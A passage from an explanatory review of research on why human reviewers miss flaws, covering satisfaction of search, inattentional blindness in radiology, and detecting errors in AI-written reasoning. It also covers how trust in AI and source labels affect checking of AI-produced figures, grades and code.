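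| | Members of the public | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Expected rate after finding the obvious face, if independent | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Actual rate after finding the obvious face | 46.2% | 47.4% |

The gap between the second and third rows is statistically significant in both groups. The public's catch rate appeared to fall by 12 points, but bias in the calculation explains about three of those, leaving a drop of about nine. The radiologists' larger drop is less certain because there were few of them and each saw only six scenes of each kind.

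Becker and colleagues' formula assumes that if finding one flaw doesn't affect the search for another, the chances of finding each are independent. This may be untrue in ordinary reviewing. A reviewer will tend to find both flaws in a document when alert and miss both when tired, which can hide a real tendency to search less well after the first find. Becker and colleagues do the calculation separately for each person, which removes differences between people but not changes in one person's alertness. An organisation that pooled the records of careful and careless reviewers could find that those who caught one flaw were more likely than average to catch the next, even if every reviewer searched less well after a find.

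### Do people stop early?

If people stop searching after their first find, they should spend less time on images with two abnormalities. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) tested this with ten observers reading chest X-rays, some with simulated nodules added. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found the nodules after 18 seconds and the original abnormalities after 25. They spent the same total time searching whether an image contained two abnormalities, one or none, but were less accurate on images with added nodules.

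Eye tracking seemed to show that radiologists can miss an abnormality even when they have looked at it for as long as they usually do before reporting one. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists reading ten chest X-rays, each with and without a nodule. The radiologists looked at the area around the original abnormality for 9.4 seconds when they missed it in an image with a nodule, and for 9.5 seconds before reporting it in an image without one.

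In another experiment, Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of satisfaction of search*, had eight radiologists read chest images containing simulated nodules, some of which also contained other abnormalities. The radiologists were worse at finding the nodules in images with another abnormality. According to the 2021 review, their eyes had landed on about 90% of the targets they missed. They looked at missed nodules for a long time only when the image was otherwise normal. When there was another abnormality, they looked at the nodule and moved on, which suggests recognition errors. The nodules did not make them worse at finding the obvious abnormalities, so the effect was confined to subtle findings.

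The evidence that readers keep searching after they find the first abnormality has gaps, although *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) calls the idea of an early exit from search incorrect. Readers may spend the same total time on an image but search the rest of it less, because looking at the first abnormality, thinking about it and reporting it also take time. *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues, 2013) could separate time spent on the nodules from time spent on the rest of the scan, because a CT scan consists of many slices and the nodules appear in only some of them. Hollingworth and colleagues report that when the researchers had added a nodule, readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total time was about the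 same.

The gaze results also cover only the spot where the missed abnormality was, and they come from just ten images. The radiologists in that 1998 experiment had looked at the spot, but in the simple displays that psychologists use, people never looked at the missed target in about half of subsequent search misses. The 2021 review suggests that the difference arises because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while the Ts in those displays could be anywhere. A reviewer of an AI-written report is probably somewhere in between, because they have some idea where errors are likely but can't be sure the errors will be there.

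In the forest experiment, Hollingworth and colleagues excluded the time participants spent reporting faces from their search times. Members of the public who missed a faint face searched for 16.5 seconds when the scene had no other face, but for 12.8 seconds in total when they had found an obvious one. Those who stopped sooner after finding an obvious face in other scenes also showed a larger drop in their catch rate for faint ones. The correlation was −0.32, so differences in stopping time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in that drop between people. The true share may be higher, because each person's drop was calculated from only 12 scenes of each kind and is very noisy. Other causes could still account for much of the variation.

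People's expectations help explain when they stop searching. Stothart and Brockmole (2019), in *"Satisfaction" in search*, sometimes asked searchers who had just found a target whether they expected to find another. As the 2021 review describes the results, searchers who were less inclined to expect a second target searched for less time after finding the first and missed more second targets. This is a correlation, and generally thorough people may both expect more targets and search longer. But it is consistent with the chest X-ray experiments, in which radiologists searched longer when researchers told them to expect more abnormal images.

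In the forest experiment, stopping sooner after a find was also reasonable. Members of the public saw 60 scenes, of which 12 contained both an obvious and a faint face, 24 only an obvious face, 12 only a faint one and 12 no face. Participants almost always found the obvious faces. The chance that a scene also contained a faint face was therefore one in three after someone found an obvious one, and about one in two after someone looked around and found nothing. Under Fanshawe's formula for an unsuccessful search, someone who gives up when the chance of a remaining target falls to 20% would search half the possible places after finding an obvious face and three-quarters after finding nothing. The participants did not know these proportions and got no feedback after the practice trials, but they could have formed a rough idea of them during the experiment. They missed more faint faces because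 they stopped sooner, but this does not prove a lapse.

### Similar targets and limited attention

According to a second theory, finding a target primes people to look for more of the same kind. An analyst who has found a wrong cost in the bus brief might check every other sum of money and ignore the reasoning. The best evidence described in the 2021 review comes from simulated baggage screening with close to 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these shared the first target's colour or category, such as a gun and bullets, and missed the fewest when the two were identical. Radiologists reading X-rays of injured patients also showed a smaller effect when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor.

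The theory cannot explain every miss, because people still missed second targets that were identical to the first. The fracture result also has another possible explanation. A major fracture may take up more of a radiologist's attention than a minor one, which would leave less for the rest of the image whether or not the two fractures look alike.

That reading belongs to the third theory, in which a found target uses up attention and working memory, the limited store for what a person has in mind. In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search* (2013), Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first was removed from the display as soon as they found it than when it stayed on the screen. In later work, researchers ended the search after the first find and showed the same display again a few trials later without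 the found target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone.

The timing of misses provides further support. People who watch a rapid stream of images often miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another, a lapse called the attentional blink. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, 2013) found the same pattern in ordinary visual search. People were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within that interval after landing on the first. Clutter around a target also made people more likely to miss it when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one.

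The theory is vague about why finding a target should use up these resources and for how long. Removing a found target may also help simply because people can no longer waste time looking back at it. The blink lasts half a second, so it can hardly explain why an analyst misses a faulty inference ten minutes after correcting a figure. If finding a flaw burdens a reviewer's memory for that long, the more likely reason is that they are still working out its consequences, such as whether the higher running cost changes the brief's conclusion.

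The 2021 review tries to unite the three theories by proposing that people keep the first target in memory as a template for what they are looking for. The template directs them towards similar items and takes up working memory until it fades, so people who search longer after finding the first target should do better. The review calls this proposal largely untested. It also gives early stopping no important role, which is hard to reconcile with the forest experiment published five years later.

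### Missing more or reporting less

The theories concern what people notice, but finding one flaw can also change how willing people are to report others. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the standard experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital X-rays. The added nodules did not affect the radiologists' accuracy, but made them markedly more reluctant to report other abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed their early experiments, they found both the same reluctance and a loss of accuracy. They could not explain why the loss of accuracy did not appear in the new experiment.

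Caldwell and colleagues found the same pattern in CT scans. When there was a nodule, readers missed more of the original abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms. They spent less time on the other slices, which suggests that they were searching less rather than demanding more evidence. In the 2015 experiment, total inspection time did not change, which points towards reluctance to report, although the total could have hidden a similar shift in how that time was spent.

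A reviewer who has already reported a serious error in an AI output may notice a doubtful inference but not mention it, because it seems petty by comparison or because one good objection seems enough. Asking the reviewer to list every remaining doubt could bring out that flaw, but it would not reveal flaws in passages they never read properly.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Checklists are the obvious remedy, since they make people look for each kind of abnormality in turn. The idea came from an unintended result in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000). Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 observers to say aloud what they were looking at as they read chest X-rays, to learn whether recognition errors or decision errors were more to blame. Most were recognition errors. Describing the search also reduced the satisfaction of search effect,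 perhaps because it made the observers more deliberate.

The researchers suspected that the observers had been following informal mental checklists, so they tried a formal one. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) found no satisfaction-of-search effect among 20 observers who used the checklist. But these observers were much less accurate overall than those who had described their search, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75 on the same set of X-rays. Removing the effect was therefore of little use, and the researchers advised against the checklist.

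The problem may have been that observers had to turn away from the image to use that checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, therefore had 20 radiologists use a spoken checklist while they looked at the image. Adding a nodule still made them reluctant to report other abnormalities, and the checklist did not reduce this. The 2021 review's statement that checklists "did affect" these errors is missing the word "not", as the original experiments show. These results concern checklists that prescribe a search order to experts who already have their own. The 2006 paper suggests that this conflict may be why describing one's own search worked better.

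In two experiments, perfect simulated computer marks on one kind of flaw helped people find that kind but not other kinds. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007), Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues gave 16 observers marks that always pointed to the added nodule and never to anything else. They found more nodules than observers in an earlier experiment without marks. But they were still worse at detecting the original abnormality when there was a nodule, with an AUC of 0.65 compared with 0.68 without one, and they seemed to require more evidence before reporting anything. Schartz and colleagues also marked nodules, but these were the subtle targets that readers tended to miss. The marks greatly improved detection of the nodules and did not make readers worse at finding the other abnormalities.

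When a patient is given a dye that makes certain organs stand out on an X-ray, radiologists report fewer of the abnormalities outside those organs than they do on plain X-rays. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked the gaze of ten radiologists and found that they spent much less time on the regions without dye. Most of their errors on these images were search errors, while most on plain X-rays were recognition or decision errors. The researchers chose the cases with the largest drop in detection, so the experiment explains how such misses arise but not how common they are. Software that highlights suspicious sentences could similarly affect where reviewers look.

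Removing the first target is the remedy with the clearest success, but only in simple laboratory displays. The 2021 review suggests trying it on medical images by covering each abnormality once the radiologist has marked it. Correcting the first flaw in a document before reading on would be a rough equivalent, but it interrupts the search. Berbaum and colleagues noticed in their 1991 experiment that interrupting observers to record when they found each abnormality made them less accurate. A reviewer who briefly notes the flaw and immediately returns to the text may lose less accuracy than one who stops to repair it.

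### Missing a flaw and choosing to stop

These experiments all used images and asked people to find everything. Applying them to AI-written text or code requires some caution, especially because many reviewers have a different task. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an output can stop at the first serious flaw, since nothing they find afterwards would change the verdict. If the analyst rejects the bus brief because of the wrong running cost, and someone commissions a new one from scratch, it does no harm that the analyst never recalculated the percentage. Reporting only one of the three flaws would then be a sensible use of time rather than a subsequent search miss.

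Stopping at the first flaw becomes a problem when people treat the partial list of flaws as complete. Suppose the analyst returns the brief with a single comment, the AI system corrects the running cost, and the analyst approves the new version after checking only that figure. The wrong percentage and the faulty inference are still there. Stopping early was reasonable when the analyst was rejecting the brief, but someone has to review the whole corrected version before it is approved.

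Whether to continue also depends on what the first flaw implies about the others. In the forest experiment, finding one face made it less likely that there was another. In AI outputs, finding one flaw may make others more likely, because a single cause, such as a bad source or a misunderstood instruction, can produce several. Suppose one brief in ten draws on poor sources and has errors in 20% of its claims, while the others have errors in 2%. Before the analyst checks anything, a given claim has a 3.8% chance of being wrong. If the first claim they check is wrong, the chance that the brief draws on poor sources rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the next claim is wrong rises to about 11%. A reviewer who relaxes at this point is making a mistake, because each further check is now about three times as likely to reveal an error.

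An organisation can't tell a miss from a decision to stop unless it knows what the reviewer was trying to do. If it asks for a verdict, it should judge the verdict. If it asks for a full list of flaws, it can compare how often reviewers report a particular subtle flaw in two versions of the same document, only one of which also contains an obvious error. This applies Berbaum's design to text. It avoids the bias that Becker and colleagues identified because it counts every report of the subtle flaw, regardless of the order in which reviewers report the flaws. Recording how long reviewers continue after finding the obvious error would help show whether those who missed the subtle one stopped reading or read past it.

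## Why do reviewers miss flaws they have looked at, and are deeper errors missed more?

Reviewers can miss a flaw they have looked at even when there is no other flaw to distract them. Radiologists look at most of the abnormalities they miss, including in images that contain only one. Wu and Wolfe report how the misses were divided in an early study of chest X-rays. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?* (2021), Wolfe, Wu and colleagues tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists reading 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a mass, and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Krupinski.

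| | Never looked at | Looked at briefly | Looked at for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Mammograms, Wolfe and colleagues | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms, Krupinski's experts | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms, Krupinski's novices | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The match between the two groups of experienced mammogram readers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Krupinski's three experts missed only eight lesions in total, and the percentages represent two, two and four lesions. Still, other estimates are similar. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search accuracy* cites research attributing 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography to incomplete search. On that estimate, radiologists look at roughly 70% of the lesions they miss.

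### Why the shares differ between tasks

Search errors matter more in lung CT. The experiment in which radiologists searched only about a quarter of the lung tissue used 40 scans with 157 artificial nodules. The 13 radiologists made 992 correct detections out of a possible 2,041, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. All but two were of nodules within about 3 cm of a point where the radiologist had looked. The searched regions contained about three-quarters of the nodules, so roughly half of the misses must have been nodules the radiologist never looked near.

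Wu and Wolfe suggest that the difference arises because a CT scan shows more clearly whether a spot is a nodule, which should reduce decision errors, but contains far more to look at, and radiologists are under pressure to move through it quickly. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers placed the nodules at random, which made the radiologists' knowledge of where real nodules tend to occur less useful. The share of missed nodules that radiologists never look at directly also varies between studies of lung scans. Drew and Williams (2017) put it at about a third in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. By analogy, someone reviewing thousands of lines of AI-written code probably makes more search errors than someone reviewing a four-page brief.

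Reviewers can look near a flaw without noticing it. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, when a radiologist's gaze was within two degrees of a mass, it landed on the mass in the next three eye movements only about a third of the time. The researchers found no evidence that radiologists covered too little of the image when they missed a mass, and attribute many of the misses to where the radiologists directed their attention, which an eye tracker cannot record.

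### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. In the best-known medical example, published in 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it.

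*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reports that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla. On average, the radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five slices that contained it, but only a third of a second looking at the gorilla. Wu and Wolfe therefore class most of these misses as recognition errors. They argue that people looking for something small, round and white direct their attention to things with those features, which a gorilla lacks.

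Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung scan. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with abnormalities that radiologists are supposed to report. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 said they had seen no sign of swollen nodes. Neither years of experience nor success at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

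The researchers then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which of several listed abnormalities it contained. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the swollen nodes. None of them reported either abnormality in a normal scan, so they weren't simply agreeing with the list. Radiologists could therefore easily see and identify the mass, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectation, because the second group had no nodules to mark and worked online.

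The gaze data are also less clear than in the gorilla experiment. Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for an average of 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it. But the times varied so much that the researchers found insufficient evidence of a difference. The mass lay outside the chest wall, away from the lungs, and some radiologists may hardly have looked there.

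### Do people filter out what they are not looking for?

The usual explanation is that people looking for one kind of thing filter out others. Laboratory experiments described by Hults and colleagues support this. When people tracked black shapes and ignored white ones, they noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. When they tracked white shapes and ignored black ones, they noticed the light grey shape more often. The unexpected shapes were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what people were looking for.

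How hard people are concentrating also affects what they notice. In another experiment in the same review, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched. An analyst checking every figure in the bus brief could overlook a faulty inference either because it is not a figure or because checking figures takes all their attention.

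One result fits the filtering explanation poorly. Researchers told some radiologists that abdominal scans came from liver donors and told others that they came from kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities. Radiologists know they should report problems anywhere in a scan, and knowing this may have protected them, though it did not protect the radiologists who missed the breast mass.

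Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine and concluded that most do not clearly demonstrate it. A strict test needs an entirely unexpected object, and someone who has noticed one odd thing may start looking for others. By this standard, a reviewer who was told to report any error and misses one is dividing their attention imperfectly rather than being inattentionally blind, because they knew errors were possible. Measures of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention but hardly predict who will notice something entirely unexpected. An organisation might therefore be able to select people who are better at looking for several known kinds of error, but not people who will notice a kind nobody had thought of.

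People may also notice more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, five experiments with 25,000 participants in total, used simple displays in which an extra line sometimes appeared. In one experiment, 29% of the people who were shown the line said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were asked to choose which side the line had been on, 64% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If those who didn't know the side guessed, about a quarter of the group knew it.

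In signal detection terms, participants had a strict criterion for saying they had noticed something. Some of the radiologists who denied seeing a gorilla may also have had a vague impression they did not trust.

### An out-of-place sentence

Inattentional blindness may occur in reading too. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. The researchers had inserted a sentence in the middle of one report, between two sentences about bones. For half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. For the others, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, which does not belong in a radiology report.

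Seventy-five percent of the physicians who received the television quotation remarked on it, compared with 22% of those who received the eye finding. The two sentences were equally out of place, but only the eye finding sounded like a medical report. This suggests that reviewers easily catch errors that break a document's style and tend to miss errors that match it. AI systems write in the expected style even when they are wrong, so their errors should more often resemble the eye finding.

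The experiment probably overstates how many physicians failed to notice the eye finding. The researchers counted physicians as noticing it only if they mentioned it, and the instructions asked for abnormalities. A physician could have read that the pupils were normal, thought it a harmless copying mistake, and not mentioned it. Without eye tracking or a direct question afterwards, we can't tell how many did this.

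### Errors in a chain of reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people detect different types of error in an AI's reasoning. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each a picture with a short description, and had an AI model write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the answers in the data set the situations came from.

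The researchers left some chains sound and put one error into each of the others. They deleted a step the conclusion needed, reversed a claim so that the chain contradicted itself, or inserted a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Then 800 online workers each read one chain and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

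| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants did not know which type of error to expect, so a difference in their readiness to object cannot explain why they caught some types more often than others. With the false-alarm rate taken from the sound chains, the pooled answers give a d′ of about 0.7 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. By this measure, omissions were about twice as hard to tell from sound reasoning as the other two types.

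Park and colleagues explain that readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to catch an omission they have to notice that something is absent. Readers may also supply the missing step without realising that the AI never justified it. But some of the omissions may not have been real errors, because people routinely leave out steps that are too obvious to mention. A reader who accepted a chain of reasoning without such a step may have judged it correctly.

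Omissions reduced trust by only about a third of a point, compared with about a full point for the other two types of error. The main reason seems to be that fewer people noticed them. Across all the flawed chains, participants who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who reported none gave 3.12. That was almost the same as the rating for sound chains, which was also below the middle of the scale. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with about 14% for the other two types.

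These ratings do not prove that noticing an error lowers trust. People who already distrust AI may report errors more readily. Everyone also answered the question about errors first, so someone who had just reported an error may have felt bound to give a low rating.

When the verdict was wrong according to the data set, participants reported more of the omissions (48% rather than 31%) and more of the contradictions (82% rather than 55%), but they also reported errors in more of the sound chains (27% rather than 4%). They did not get better at telling good reasoning from bad, and for omissions d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. People who disliked the conclusion seem to have objected more readily. These estimates are rough, because 4% probably represents only about four people. It is also debatable whether reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict can be entirely sound.

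### Does fluent writing hide deep errors?

Park and colleagues' experiment partly supports the idea that AI's polished prose conceals its deeper mistakes. They reworded the chains to sound hesitant, neutral or confident, and 50% of participants reported an error in hesitant chains, 47% in neutral ones and 41% in confident ones. The effect was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

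These averages appear to include the sound chains, where reporting an error is a false alarm, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to object rather than less able to notice errors. Confidence is also different from fluency. Nearly all the edited chains still read smoothly, yet participants caught two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details, so fluent writing evidently does not hide every error. The omissions may have escaped notice because they left no trace in the text, however well it was written. To separate this explanation from the effect of fluency, researchers would have to put the same errors into polished and clumsy versions of a text.

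Whether reviewers miss deeper errors more often also depends on what "deep" means. Catching a contradiction is harder than spotting a misspelling because the reader must compare two statements, but participants did it fairly well when the statements were a few lines apart. The faulty inference in the bus brief is closer to an omission, because the brief never considers the railway closure as an alternative explanation. The experiment suggests that reviewers would often miss it, although paid online workers judging moral situations are a limited guide to specialists reviewing work in their own field. Code and mathematical proofs differ further, because a reviewer can run a program and a computer can check a formal proof for missing steps.

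Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Omissions were the hardest type of error for them to detect too. In a separate comparison of instructions, the models detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a description of the types of error, with a false-alarm rate of 20% both times. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. At least for these models, much of the difficulty came from not being told to look for missing steps. The researchers did not test whether the same instructions would help people.

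### Failing to notice and not knowing

A reviewer who misses an error may have failed to notice it or may not know enough to recognise it as an error. In Krupinski's study, lesions that were looked at briefly and passed over made up a larger share of the novices' misses than of the experts'. The eye-tracking record would be the same whether the novices weren't paying attention or hadn't yet learned what a lesion looks like.

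Hindsight can't reliably show why a reviewer missed a flaw, because a flaw is easier to see once someone knows where it is. *Why we still miss breast cancers* states that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, and classifies these as errors of perception. But Wolfe and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced readers' attention went sooner to cancers on mammograms that clinics had caught than to ones that clinics had missed, which suggests that the missed cancers were harder to find.

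A better method is to ask about the flaw directly, as Williams and colleagues did with their second group of radiologists. Almost all of that group identified the breast mass when it was on a list of possibilities, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why two-thirds of the first group missed it. Park and colleagues didn't ask participants about the flaw directly, so the 61% who reported no error in chains with an omission may have overlooked the gap or judged the missing step unnecessary.

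The same method would work for the bus brief. Suppose someone asks the analyst whether anything besides the fare cut could explain the new passengers. If the analyst immediately mentions the railway closure, they had the knowledge but did not apply it while reading. If they see nothing wrong even when shown the sentences about the closure and the fare cut side by side, spending longer on the brief would not have helped, and the brief needs a reviewer who knows more about how passengers respond to disruptions.

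## Do people who distrust an AI catch more of its errors?

A reviewer who knows enough to recognise a flaw may still let it through because they trust the system that produced it. Research gives no simple answer on whether suspicious reviewers catch more flaws, partly because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. In some studies, it is a lasting attitude to AI that people bring to the task and that a questionnaire can measure. In others, it is a belief that comes from a source label, which attributes the work to an AI or a person. In a few, it is a belief about one model, based on its record of right and wrong answers.

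These kinds of trust can conflict. The analyst checking the bus brief may dislike AI in general but assume that it will get the sums right, and may also remember that this system cited two bad sources last week.

### People who are sceptical of AI in general

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each participant saw ten tables. Each table came with a figure for one category of emissions in one year, "according to the AI", and participants said whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen these figures so they could control the errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

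A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures than the other half. It also rejected more correct ones, but was more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity, though they show the size of its effect in charts, not percentages.

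Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. For one company the AI's figure was right, but seeing this required knowing that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly. Distrusting the AI does not give people that kind of knowledge, and here it would have made them even more likely to reject a correct figure.

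### Why the link with attitude may mislead

The researchers measured participants' attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may have caught more errors for reasons other than their scepticism. They may be more careful, better at reading tables, or more familiar with the ways AI fails. Participants took the survey before the task, so the task cannot have made them sceptical, but years of careful checking might have. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but these are poor measures of skill.

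Only 39% of the people who took the survey went on to check the figures, so the researchers recruited others who had never seen it. The new recruits performed much like the participants who favoured AI. Perhaps most people who do such work online like AI, or perhaps the survey group differed from the new recruits in some other way.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar association. In its second experiment, participants who accepted more of a biased AI's advice also tended to trust the use of AI in health more (r = 0.35). This correlation accounts for about an eighth of the variation between people, and it also doesn't show what caused what.

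Beck and colleagues' experiment came close to testing induced suspicion. For half of the participants, the first three figures were all wrong, and for the other half they were all right. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. The result seems to conflict with earlier research, summarised in the paper, in which people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than people overall. But nobody told Beck and colleagues' participants that the first three figures were wrong, and some may not have noticed.

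The researchers also tried to motivate participants to check more carefully by offering half of them a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it, or because they were already doing their best.

The researchers also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. The researchers present this as a harmful shortcut because more errors got through. However, accuracy was slightly higher with the extra typing (68% compared with 66%), and it did not differ in the fuller statistical model. A few seconds of extra work seem to have made people less willing to reject figures, the opposite of the effect of scepticism, but no less accurate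 overall.

### Marks from a colleague or an AI

Researchers can randomly assign source labels, though not people's lifelong attitudes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise, a list showing which of the five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system.

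Some teachers saw work with four of the five parts correct, so the student deserved 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one part correct, so the student deserved 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the mark the student deserved. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be off by three points.

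| | Average error, mark from a colleague | Average error, mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure of 22% is this difference divided by 1.38. It measures how much error remained in the marks, not how many fewer teachers noticed the mistake.

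The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the effect of the label did differ significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together. Under both labels, teachers left larger errors in lenient marks than in harsh ones.

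The teachers rated the AI below the human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. The experiment shows that people with a low opinion of AI graders can still defer to one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, went further and concluded that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", as Dolan reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). But the experiment compared labels rather than trusting and distrustful teachers, so the most distrustful teachers may have deferred less than the others.

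It is unclear why the direction of the error should matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, and perceived ability accounted for most of the effect in their analysis. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. They may also have taken a colleague's harsh mark for an ordinary slip and the AI's for the result of a strict rule. The researchers did find that teachers' opinion of the colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the AI did not.

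For harsh marks, the label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Dolan quotes Megalokonomou calling this pattern striking, but according to the paper, it should be interpreted cautiously because some differences between groups could be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about searching for subtle flaws, because the list of correct answers made the right mark easy to work out. Teachers who left a harsh mark in place could see the evidence against it, like the pathology experts who abandoned their own correct estimates in favour of an AI's. Looking harder would not have prevented the teachers' mistake, which was one of judgement.

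### Labels on code

Software engineers say they are much warier of AI-written work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a reviewer has to approve. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI.

| Share of respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
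|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they cannot resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review because it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

In addition, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. They also gave higher priority to inspecting tests, checking how the change fits the rest of the program, and running the code. The survey only records what people believe they do, so it does not show whether they catch more faults.

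The eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues gives some reason to doubt such reports. All the code came from projects people wrote before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Different engineers saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code cannot explain the results. Engineers spent 15 seconds looking at one six-line passage without the label and about 20 seconds with it. The label added about 15 seconds for a more complex 25-line passage and made little difference for very short ones.

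Many of the engineers said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades stayed the same length, which gives no sign of closer inspection. They could still have thought harder about the code without moving their eyes differently, and the experiment did not measure whether they found more faults.

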